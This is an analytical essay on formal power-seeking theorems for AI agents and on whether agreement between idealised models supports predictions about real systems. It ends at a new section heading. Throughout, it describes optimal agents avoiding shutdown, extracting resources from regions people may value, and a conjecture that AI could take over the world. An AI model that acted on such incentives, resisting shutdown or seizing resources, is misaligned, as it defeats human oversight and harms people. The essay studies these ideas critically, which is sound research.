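# How much theorems about toy environments tell us about real-world AI power-seeking

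## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. Steve Omohundro argued for a version of it in a 2008 paper on the "basic drives" of AI systems, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an influential version in 2012. The thesis supports the worry in AI safety that an advanced system with an ordinary-looking goal might resist shutdown and compete with people for resources, because both would help it reach that goal. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador replied in 2019 that this worry attributes human drives to machines that need not have them.

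For years the case for the thesis was mostly informal. A power-seeking theorem is a proof that, under stated assumptions, most goals favour actions that keep more options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved the best-known results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that most later theorems build on their model. These proofs use idealised environments, and people who accept the mathematics still disagree about how much it tells us about real AI systems. Much of that disagreement depends on exactly what the theorems prove.

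### Environments, goals and optimal policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour through numerical rewards. Its standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the notation of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities P, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. It is finite if S and A are finite. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is everything on the screen at one moment, an action is a direction of movement, and the transition probabilities describe where Pac-Man and the ghosts are likely to be next. In any MDP, these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Because of this Markov property, an agent that knows the current state gains nothing from remembering how it got there.

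The theorems represent an agent's goal as a reward function R, which gives each state a number. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away is worth half as much as the same reward now, while at γ close to 1 the agent is very patient. Without discounting (γ = 1), the sum of rewards can grow without limit, so Turner and colleagues instead use the long-run average reward, which isn't affected by rewards the agent collects only once.

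A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An optimal policy gets the highest possible total reward from every state, and V\*(s) is the total it gets from state s. Every finite discounted MDP has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness. Optimality is a demanding standard because an optimal agent never errs, however large the environment is.

Turner and colleagues compare goals by holding the environment fixed and varying the reward function. They describe a policy by a list with one entry per state. Each entry counts how often the agent will visit that state, with later visits discounted by γ. The policy's value is the sum of each entry times that state's reward. The set of all such lists available from a state s, written F(s), formally represents the agent's options at s. If s is a shutdown state that the agent can never leave, F(s) contains exactly one list,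 in which every visit is to s.

### POWER

Philosophers often understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number by averaging the optimal value of a state over a probability distribution of reward functions. They make two adjustments and write the result in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

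Here E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. POWER is then roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from now on if its goal is chosen at random. An action "seeks POWER" relative to another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER.

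A state's POWER depends heavily on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all its probability on a single reward function that gives 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to everything else, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. A general claim that shutdown has little POWER therefore needs either a particular distribution or a way to make statements about most distributions.

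### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues took the latter course, using orbits. Suppose a reward function gives three states the rewards 5, 2 and 0. Those three numbers can be assigned to the states in six ways, and the six resulting reward functions form one orbit. More generally, the orbit of a reward function contains every function produced by permuting which state gets which reward. Distributions over reward functions have orbits defined in the same way, and a single known goal is the special case in which one function has all the probability.

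A statement such as "x has at least as much POWER as y for most reward functions" then means that, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions give x strictly more POWER as give y strictly more. Excluding ties, x therefore has more POWER than y for at least half of the reward functions in each orbit.

The theorems count the members of an orbit and give each the same weight, though the paper acknowledges in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others in practice. The count becomes a probability only if we assume a distribution over goals. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the distribution over goals unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, so a claim about "most" of the orbit is a claim about that distribution over goals.

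### The POWER theorem and the optimality theorem

The POWER theorem compares two states. If F(s) contains a relabelled copy of F(s′), then for every discount factor

POWER(s) ≥ POWER(s′) for most reward functions.

Swapping pairs of states and leaving the others alone produces a relabelled copy. The copy need only cover those options at s′ that are uniquely best for some goal. In the paper's illustration, an agent can be in one of two small rooms with two states each. In the left room, it can either rest in one particular state or go back and forth between the two. In the right room, it can rest in either state. Swapping each left-hand state with its right-hand counterpart turns every option in the left room into an option in the right room, which has one more option besides.

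The proof uses the same swap. If a goal makes the left room more valuable than the right, exchanging the two rooms' rewards reverses the ranking, because the right room then offers everything the left room did before, and the left room offers no more than the right room did. So each goal that favours the left room has a partner in its orbit that favours the right. No two goals share a partner, because repeating the swap recovers the original goal. The goals that favour the left room therefore cannot outnumber the rest.

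If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the state in the right room has POWER 2/3 at every discount factor γ. The state in the left room has POWER near 2/3 when the agent is very impatient (γ near 0), but this falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because an agent that gets more reward in the awkward state can be there only every other step. An inescapable shutdown state has POWER 1/2.

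The optimality theorem concerns actions and is closer to a prediction about behaviour. Suppose an agent in state s can take action a or a′, and the options that follow a contain a relabelled copy of those that follow a′. Then for most reward functions, and for every discount factor, a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal.

This also requires that the states beyond a and a′ be reachable from s only by taking one of those two actions there (or an action with identical effects). Otherwise the swap can fail, because it may move a goal's best state from behind a′ to behind a when some third action reaches that state faster. Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019) gives an example of how alternative routes undermine such arguments. Someone who must reach a random point on Earth will usually start by driving to the airport, but not if they own a private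 jet that can take off from anywhere.

The two theorems prove different things, and the definition of POWER does not by itself imply that optimal agents seek it. An appendix to the paper contains a small environment in which the action with more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals under the uniform distribution.

### A worked example: the hub and the off switch

A related result, for agents that do not discount future rewards, applies to shutdown. An environment with six states illustrates it. From a starting state, the agent can either enter a state called *off*, where it stays permanently, or move to a hub. From the hub, it must move to one of three end states, A, B or C, where it also stays permanently.

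With no discounting, only the rewards at off, A, B and C matter, because the agent passes through the start and the hub only once each. If those four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, there are 24 possible arrangements. Shutdown is optimal exactly when off has the 4, which happens in 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by going to the hub. Assigning six distinct rewards to all six states gives 720 arrangements and the same proportion, with the hub optimal in 540 and shutdown in 180.

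The swap argument also applies here. In any arrangement where shutdown is best, swapping the reward of off with that of A, B or C makes the hub best, so each such arrangement has three counterparts in which the hub is best. The general theorem requires only one such swap, so it guarantees only half of each orbit, whereas in this example the hub is best in three quarters. With n end states reachable through the hub, the share is n/(n + 1).

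For POWER, suppose the rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. An agent at the hub collects the hub's reward once and then the largest of three rewards forever. The formula excludes the hub's own reward and rescales the rest, leaving the expected maximum of three uniform draws, which is 3/4. At off, only one reward is available, so POWER is 1/2. The 3/4 is an average reward and the 18 in 24 is a share of goals, so they match only because the rewards are uniform.

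| | Off | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements of four distinct rewards in which going there is optimal (no discounting) | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| POWER with independent uniform rewards | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The absence of discounting matters a good deal. For a discounting agent, the hub's own reward counts, and under the uniform distribution the probability that going to the hub is optimal is 1/2 + γ/4, rising from 1/2 for a wholly short-sighted agent to 3/4 for a perfectly patient one. With other rewards, shutdown can be optimal in most arrangements. If off, the hub, A, B and C have the rewards −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000 in some order, and γ = 1/2, shutdown is optimal in 66 of the 120 arrangements, because the agent can reach the end states only through the hub, which may carry a large penalty. The optimality theorem's relabelling condition fails here because an agent that enters off stays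 there permanently, while an agent that goes to the hub must take another step before it reaches a permanent state.

This is why Turner and colleagues state their shutdown result, a corollary, for the undiscounted case. If an agent could come to rest in more than one state, then for any one of those states, at least half of the reward functions in each orbit make it optimal to end up in a different one. When the state is a shutdown state with no exit, ending up elsewhere means never entering it, so optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, the "game over" screen is one of thousands of resting states, so most reward functions over the game's states favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the usual score. Thorstad's simplified presentation omits the corollary and derives the ranking of shutdown from the discounted theorem, but Turner and colleagues base their claim about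 shutdown on the corollary.

The result applies to shutdown in the same way as to any other single destination. In the hub example, A, B and C are each the best destination in 6 of the 24 arrangements, just as shutdown is. Shutdown looks special because the model makes it a single state with no way out, while continued operation branches into many states. The result also ranks the choices in only one situation, so it does not imply that a given goal favours the option-preserving choice in most of the situations an agent will meet.

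### What the authors disclaimed and what they conjectured

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents in most real tasks see only part of their environment, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that irregular randomness can break the symmetry on which the proofs rely. They write that the results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They expected the key conclusions to generalise, but that is a forecast about future theory.

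The claim that would matter most for safety is a conjecture. Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues suggest that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They give no proof and acknowledge that they do not formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Such a proof is hard to state in their model. John Wentworth observed in a review of Turner's post, and Turner agreed, that a state in these MDPs is a single object without parts, so it is difficult even to express the idea of a resource or of two agents competing for one.

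In the introduction to the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This goes far beyond what the theorems prove. But a year later, Turner added a note to the 2019 post, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

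### From theorem to prediction

Getting from these results to a forecast about an actual AI system takes four steps, and the proofs supply none of them.

The theorems apply only to environments with the right structure. Turner and colleagues think that many environments have it, since those in reinforcement learning are often regular. For example, a robot that can work in any of three similar rooms has three similar sets of long-run outcomes. But the relabelling has to be exact, and in some small environments keeping options open is a detour for most goals. Representing shutdown as one state is also a modelling decision, because the real world isn't already divided into states.

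The theorems in the 2021 paper also assume that the agent chooses optimally. An appendix gives an example of how much this can matter. An agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to two outcomes that are easy to reach. The right door leads to three, but two of these each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. By the POWER theorem, the right door leads to more POWER for most goals. But an agent that learns by trial and error will in practice never find those two outcomes, so it effectively has more options on the left. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument to many decision procedures that are not optimal, provided that permuting their parameters can redirect their choices.

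Another issue is the distribution of goals. A majority of an orbit is a majority of the ways of shuffling rewards among states, and nobody chooses an AI system's goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking where their conditions hold. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find a goal without the bad incentives. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people and training processes arrive at goals, and critics doubt that counting permutations is relevant to it at all.

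Finally, keeping options open must amount to a dangerous kind of power. But the paper counts a robot that crosses a room without smashing a vase as preserving options, and that is how we want robots to behave. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claims that many agents would pursue it and that they would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems bear most directly on the first. Agents usually have several goals, and some may count against taking what would serve the others, just as a person who could use more money has other goals that count against robbing a bank.

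How well the theorems predict behaviour may also depend on how much power an agent could gain. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal but argues that in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by power, in any sense of power that would make it such a goal. In those situations, knowing that agents tend to seek power does not help predict what they will do. Tarsney expects the results to be more informative about agents with a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

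## The view that agreement between different models supports the prediction

No real AI system faces a finite MDP with a perfectly symmetrical set of options, and a forecast based on one idealised model deserves little trust. The forecast seems more credible if models with different idealisations lead to the same conclusion. Several researchers have proved, using different models, that agents with a wide range of goals tend to gain options or resources. Biologists and economists often defend unrealistic models by pointing to such agreement, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about how strongly it supports a model's predictions.

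### Robustness analysis and the Volterra principle

In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins described the method, now called robustness analysis, and summarized it as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Schupbach, *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, 2018). Any model of a complicated system has to simplify, and it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models all lead to similar results, those results depend relatively little on the details of any one model.

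In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt supported this view with a short calculation. If n methods all detect the same result, and each has an independent probability p of being wrong, the probability that they are all wrong is pⁿ. For three methods that are each wrong one time in ten, that probability is one in a thousand.

Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, gave a fuller account. A modeller looks for a prediction common to several models, identifies the structure the models share, and concludes that, other things being equal, if the structure is present, the predicted result will follow. Philosophers call such a conditional statement a robust theorem.

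The usual example is the Volterra principle, which Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, examined across a family of ecological models. During the First World War, when there was less fishing in the Adriatic, predators became more abundant. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

dx/dt = ax − bxy

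dy/dt = −cy + kxy

Prey multiply at rate a, and predators eat them. Predators die at rate c and multiply by eating. The constants b and k set how strongly predation reduces the prey and increases the predators. The populations rise and fall around x = c/k prey and y = a/b predators, the levels at which neither would change. Fishing, or a poison that kills the same fraction m of both species, lowers a by m and raises c by m. With a = 1, b = 0.02, c = 0.5 and k = 0.005, the levels are 100 prey and 50 predators. With m = 0.2, they become 140 prey and 40 predators, so killing both species helps the prey.

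No ecologist believes everything in these equations, in which prey can never hide and crowding never slows the growth of the predators. But the result held when modellers let prey take cover, limited how much each predator could eat and added random fluctuations, and even when they replaced the equations with simulations of individual animals. All these models kept what ecologists call negative coupling, in which more predators slow the growth of the prey and more prey speed up the growth of the predators. The Volterra principle is therefore a claim about what happens if a system is negatively coupled. Ecologists still have to study the fish in a particular bay to find out whether they form such a system.

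In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) restate their 2010 account, which distinguishes a model's substantial assumptions from its tractability assumptions. Substantial assumptions represent the mechanism that interests the modeller. Tractability assumptions make the mathematics manageable, and the modeller often knows they are false. If a result still holds when the tractability assumptions change and the substantial ones stay the same, we have reason to think it doesn't depend on the falsehoods.

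A comparable conditional for power-seeking might be that, other things being equal, if a system's choices depend on how it values outcomes, and one action keeps many more outcomes or resources within reach than another, the system takes the first action under most ways of valuing outcomes. Several assumptions in the 2021 theorems of Turner and colleagues, including perfect optimisation, discounting and full knowledge of the current state, may then serve only to make the proofs tractable. One can find out whether the conclusion needs these assumptions by trying to prove it without them.

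### A model with resources

Resources are hard to express in those MDPs, but *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) had started from resources five years earlier. Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and wanted to formalize Omohundro's argument about basic drives.

Their universe consists of n regions, each in some state. At every step the agent acts in each region. It also owns a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions, and the resources that it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be fuel, but it can also be a machine, a technique, or whatever the agent needs in order to reach a distant region. The agent can always halt, which costs nothing. Its utility is a sum with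 one term per region,

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

which it evaluates at the final state, and it carries out the feasible plan with the highest utility.

An agent may extract resources even from a region i to which it is indifferent, meaning that Uᵢ has the same value in every state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan within a region a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources and causes no permanent loss of resources. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later generate enough to replace it. Let u be the highest utility that the agent can achieve in the other regions without any resources from i. If a cheap lunch in i would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere worth more than u, then every optimal plan extracts resources from i.

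The proof is that a plan that extracts nothing from region i achieves at most u elsewhere, while the plan with the cheap lunch achieves more. The two plans do equally well in i itself because the agent is indifferent to what happens there. The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about i. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the agent will still exploit the region as long as the plan achieves more than u + Δ elsewhere.

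In a toy case called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. Suppose that it values the four bits of region g, which all start at 0, and doesn't care about the four bits of region h. If it works only within g, it has to burn one bit to get the energy to flip another, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns all of h, it can flip all four bits of g. Now suppose that the bits in h start at 1, and that the agent values each of them at w and each 1 in g at 1. Leaving h alone is worth 2 + 4w and burning all of it is worth 4, so the agent destroys h whenever w is below 1/2. Above 1/2 it leaves h alone, but only because h was already in the state it likes best. In general, an optimal agent in this universe burns or sets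 to 1 every bit in a region it cares about, except for at most one that it leaves at 0.

Unlike the MDP theorems, this model includes resources, doesn't discount, and requires no symmetry between options. It also doesn't rely on counting goals, since the result holds for every utility function that meets the condition. But the model doesn't show how many goals meet that condition, or how likely an actual system is to be indifferent to the places where people live.

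The argument also depends heavily on the notion of a cheap lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave us alone. They reply that plentiful energy elsewhere gives an agent no reason to forgo the energy here, unless taking it uses more resources than it yields. Similarly, they conclude that an agent would trade with people only while trade yielded more than seizure. Both points are correct within the model, but whether seizing resources from people is a cheap lunch depends on how well people could resist, which is an empirical question whose answer will differ a lot between systems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares limit their conclusion about trade to machines much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

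### The retargetability theorem

The agent in the resource model is still a perfect maximiser, and the paper presenting the model acknowledges that this makes the agent more or less omniscient. Sceptics could reasonably suspect that both results come from this one unrealistic feature. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* removes this assumption. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that the earlier proof really depended on a property they call retargetability.

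Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be a parameter setting that steers the choice between them. θ is usually a reward function, but it could be anything that can be permuted. Write p(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in A. The procedure favours A at θ if p(A | θ) is greater than p(B | θ). The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations with the following properties.

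1. Applied to any setting in the orbit that favours A, each permutation gives a setting that favours B.
2. The new setting is one that the procedure allows.
3. Two different permutations never lead to the same new setting, even if they start from different settings that favour A.

The theorem then states that in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. To see why, suppose that k settings in an orbit favour A. Each of the n permutations turns them into k settings that favour B, and these n sets don't overlap, so at least nk settings favour B. Excluding ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the settings in the orbit therefore favour B. When n = 1, this is the swap argument behind the 2021 theorems. The version with larger n proves a conjecture from the 2021 paper that a larger advantage in options gives a proportionally larger majority.

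The condition doesn't require the agent to choose well. It also doesn't refer to what the agent can see, so the parameter may assign values to observations, such as the image on a screen, instead of to the true states of the environment. The theorem therefore doesn't require full observability. It doesn't assume a finite environment either, although Turner and Tadepalli say they don't see how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

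A version of Pac-Man with three possible endings shows how broad the condition is. Pac-Man can either die immediately to a nearby ghost (set A) or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple (set B). There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. For each procedure, the table gives the number of assignments that make Pac-Man more likely to survive, equally likely to survive or die, and more likely to die.

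| Procedure | Survival likelier | Equally likely | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best ending | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Takes the worst ending | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann-rational (temperature 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer (threshold 3) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks an ending at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes to the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses options with probability proportional to the exponential of their utility, so it usually picks the best one but sometimes picks a worse one. It survives with probability 0.007 when death has utility 10, and with probability 0.993 when death has utility 5. A satisficer picks at random among the options that are good enough, which here means those with utility of at least 3. Every procedure in the table is retargetable except the stubborn one, which goes to the ghost whatever the utilities are.

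An appendix to the paper proves the general result for seven procedures: taking the best option, taking the worst, choosing with Boltzmann probabilities, satisficing, breaking ties at random, sampling a few options and taking the best of them, and "quantilising", which means picking at random from the top fraction of options. More generally, the result holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. In each case, B must contain n copies of A, and the swaps that produce the copies must leave the total set of options unchanged. The proofs therefore need the same environmental symmetry as the 2021 theorems.

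Including satisficers and quantilisers matters for safety because researchers have proposed both as milder alternatives to maximisers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares named such limited optimisation as one of two ways to avoid the dangers their model predicts. According to the theorem, limited optimisation doesn't reverse the tendency to favour survival, though it may weaken it. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the orders strictly favour survival for all the procedures they tabulate, but by their own figures the satisficer strictly favours survival in only two of six orders and has an even chance of dying in the other four. It counts as tending to survive because no order makes death more likely than survival.

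The random procedure is more awkward for reading the theorem as a fact about goals. It ignores utility entirely, yet it "tends to seek power" in every order because two of the three endings on the list involve staying alive. The agent that seeks out the worst ending poses the same difficulty. The breadth of the result is evidence that optimality was never essential. It also suggests that the result depends mostly on the sizes of the two sets, whose contents the modeller chooses.

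### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge* to show how it works in a large environment. In this Atari game, the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game was notoriously difficult for AI because it rarely gives rewards.

On its first move, the agent has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If it greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, then in each orbit at least four times as many reward functions lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to climb down. The same ratio holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries the actions and settles on the one that seems best. If the agent will die unless it climbs down, counting actions implies that it usually dies, whereas counting long-run outcomes implies that it usually survives, because death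 rules out nearly all other outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli therefore distinguish procedures that can be retargeted over immediate actions from those that can be retargeted over eventual outcomes. They think that only the second kind is of much concern, and that it is also the kind with practical uses.

The result for eventual outcomes concerns the image on the screen after 1,000 steps, and whether the agent has left the first room by then. Far more images are possible if it has, because there are more rooms, more scores and more combinations of items. Let n be the number of images that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. If the agent chooses the final image with the highest reward, leaving is best under at least n times as many reward functions as staying, and n is very large.

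This agent can search through every possible sequence of 1,000 moves, and nobody builds such agents. So the paper turns to agents that learn, with a reward that depends only on the items they hold at the end. The parameter is now a list of four weights, one for each kind of item. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to get out of the first room under any weights, so nobody can retarget it in the required sense. A better algorithm might learn to explore three more rooms and fetch a sword. If an agent trained this way stays in the first room, the key there must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights makes the agent leave to get the sword. An algorithm that explores the whole level, as Go-Explore probably can, would be even easier to retarget.

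The guarantee is much weaker when a goal is set by four weights than when it can be any assignment of rewards to individual images. With arbitrary rewards, an enormous majority of goals lead the agent to leave, but most of these are goals that reward one particular image more than another for no reason, and nobody would train an agent on them. With four weights and a single swap, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the orderings lead the agent to leave, ties aside. The paper's arguments about learned agents in the game are also less formal than its theorem.

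The broader argument is that developers value a training method because it can produce agents for many different tasks, so better methods should be easier to retarget, and their agents should show the tendency to seek power more strongly. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that existing agents were harmless in this respect only because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown. They present parts of this argument as speculation, in particular the idea that different training rewards would instil different internal goals. But the link between usefulness and retargetability is plausible on its own, and it gives a reason to expect the theorem's condition to hold for real training methods. There was never a similar reason to expect the assumption of optimality to hold.

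### Whether agreement is evidence

The results give the prediction respectable support if they are treated as robustness analysis, though Turner and Tadepalli do not describe their work that way. The tendency to keep options open remains when the agent is no longer optimal and can no longer observe its whole environment. A quite different model yields a similar conclusion about resources.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober set out the standard objection in 1993. Levins asked for models that share an assumption, so his method guarantees that they are not independent. If the first model gives the result because of the shared assumption, we should expect the second to give it too. Agreement shows that the result is true only when we know that one of the models is true but don't know which. But nobody thinks that a real AI system satisfies the assumptions of any of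 the models discussed here.

Suppose someone starts with even odds on a hypothesis and then learns of three results, each three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the results are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. If all three depend entirely on one shared assumption, the first result moves the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The odds then stay near that level, because the other two results would have followed from the first whether or not the hypothesis was true.

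This is only an analogy, because a theorem is not a random observation. It follows from its premises whether or not any AI system ever seeks power, so nobody can sensibly assign it a likelihood ratio of three. But the point about double counting still applies. The retargetability theorem generalises the 2021 result using the same kind of permutation argument. It shows that the earlier proof assumed more than it had to, but it isn't independent evidence for the same conclusion.

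In 2011 the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova went further and argued that robustness analysis helps scientists to discover hypotheses but never to confirm them. One of their reasons is a dilemma, which Odenbaugh summarises in *Robustness Redux*. If modellers replace a worrying idealisation with a true assumption, they could have used that assumption from the start and had no need of robustness. If they replace it with another idealisation, the worry remains. And modellers only ever replace some of their idealisations, so the result may still depend on the rest.

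One of their examples comes from auction theory. The revenue equivalence theorem states that, under certain conditions, different kinds of auction bring the seller the same expected revenue. The theorem still holds when many of its assumptions are changed, but it fails if the bidders' valuations are not independent of one another, and in real auctions they often aren't. Someone who had varied only the other assumptions would have grown more confident in a prediction that was wrong for many real auctions.

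Kuorikoski and colleagues concede part of this. They write that robustness analysis doesn't confirm anything in the way that data do, and that a result that depends on a substantial assumption known to be false gets no support from surviving other changes. That is their answer to the auction example, in which robustness analysis correctly located the weak point. But they reject the demand that modellers replace every false assumption with a true one, because only reality itself would meet it, and by the same standard no model could represent a causal mechanism.

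Defenders of this view also use a more modest idea of independence, in which false assumptions are independent if we have no prior reason to think that they distort the result in the same direction. Geographical economists, for instance, find that firms cluster when transport is cheap, whether they assume that its cost rises in proportion to distance or that a fraction of the goods "melts" on the way like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but we have no prior reason to think that they share a bias. Replacing a maximiser with a satisficer or a Boltzmann-rational agent meets this test reasonably well, because these agents err in different ways. However, agreement among the three gives weaker support than this suggests, because they all treat outcomes symmetrically, so that relabelling the outcomes relabels the choice, and the proof uses exactly this symmetry.

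Schupbach drops the requirement that results be independent and proposes that a new result supports a hypothesis when it rules out a rival explanation. When the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827, one possible explanation was a vital force in the pollen. He then saw the same motion in powdered minerals, which ruled out that explanation. The experiments shared most of their set-up and were far from independent, but each could still rule out a rival explanation.

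The retargetability theorem looks stronger on this account than it did under the odds. A sceptic in 2021 could have explained the result as an artefact of perfect optimisation, but the theorem shows that it also holds for satisficers and Boltzmann-rational agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model likewise counts against the idea that the conclusion depends entirely on permuting rewards among states. But no variation so far rules out the explanation that the modellers built the conclusion in by how they defined the outcomes, or by assuming that gaining resources has no lasting downside.

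Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account doesn't carry over well from experiments to models. The motion of molecules in water explains why Brown's particles moved, but a fact about the world can't by itself explain why some equations have a certain solution. To explain the agreement between models, we also have to suppose that the models are adequate for finding out whether the result holds in the world, and that they aren't right by luck. Harris compares this to reading a bathroom scale, where one's weight explains the number on the display only if the scale works. The objection has some force here, because a tendency of real AI systems to seek power could explain the agreement between these theorems only if the theorems' models are good guides to real AI systems, which is the point in dispute.

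Orzack, Sober and McLoone renewed the criticism in 2025, arguing that once a set of assumptions has been proved to entail a result, the statement that it does is a tautology, and learning a tautology should not change an ideal reasoner's beliefs. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, accepts this for ideal reasoners but denies that it matters for real people. Before a proof exists, people are unsure which assumptions a result needs. When someone derives the result without a suspect assumption, they should become less confident that this assumption was responsible and more confident that the assumptions the models share were. The gain in confidence is incremental, involves no new data, and is negligible if everyone already expected the suspect assumption to be irrelevant.

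That seems the right way to think about the power-seeking theorems. There was good reason to suspect that the results depended on assuming optimal agents, since it was far from obvious that satisficers would behave the same way. The newer proofs should therefore reassure anyone who doubted the theorems mainly because real systems are not optimal, but they do little to address other doubts.

Kuorikoski and colleagues' defence also depends on a community of modellers with different backgrounds, some of whom have an incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile. They write that no amount of robustness analysis will bring a field closer to the truth if it never questions its core assumptions. This condition may not hold for research on power-seeking theorems, which is a small field. Turner co-wrote both the 2021 and the 2022 papers, and most later theorems build on the same model.

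### Which assumptions the theorems share

The models do differ, but the differences fall into a few groups. Different proofs change how the agent chooses, what it sees, when rewards count and what power consists of. In other work, Krakovna and Kramár count only goals that fit an agent's training, and Tarsney replaces MDPs with an abstract decision-theoretic framework.

The assumptions that stay fixed mostly concern the connection between the model and the world. In each case the modeller decides what counts as one outcome or one region. Gaining the extra options or resources has no lasting downside. In the 2021 theorems this follows from the relabelling condition or the lack of discounting, in the resource model it is part of the definition of a cheap lunch, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* only the final screen counts. None of the models includes other agents who notice that a system is gaining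 power and try to stop it, though the resource model could treat them as part of a region whose behaviour the agent predicts. None of the proofs gives the probability that a real system will have one goal rather than another. If any of these assumptions is false in a way that matters, it undermines all three results.

| Assumption | Turner and colleagues (2021) | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Turner and Tadepalli | Varied or shared |
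|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent chooses | Optimally | Optimally | By any retargetable procedure | Varied |
| What the agent knows | The current state | The effects of every plan | No restriction | Varied |
| When value counts | Discounted over time, or as a long-run average | At the final state | No restriction; at the final screen in the game | Varied |
| What power consists of | Access to more options | More resources | Access to a larger set of outcomes | Varied |
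| Symmetry between options | Required | Not required | Required, through the effect of permutations | Partly varied |
| Goals that the result covers | At least half of each orbit, ties aside | All that are nearly indifferent to a region whose resources help elsewhere | At least n/(n + 1) of each orbit, ties aside | Partly varied |
| What counts as one outcome or region | The modeller decides | The modeller decides | The modeller decides | Shared |
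| Lasting cost of gaining options or resources | None | None | None in the game | Shared |
| Other agents who resist | Not modelled | Not modelled separately | Not modelled | Shared |
| Boundary between agent and environment | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed in the examples | Shared |
| Probability that a real system has a given goal | Not supplied | Not supplied | Not supplied | Shared |

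## The view that the theorems are illustrative at best

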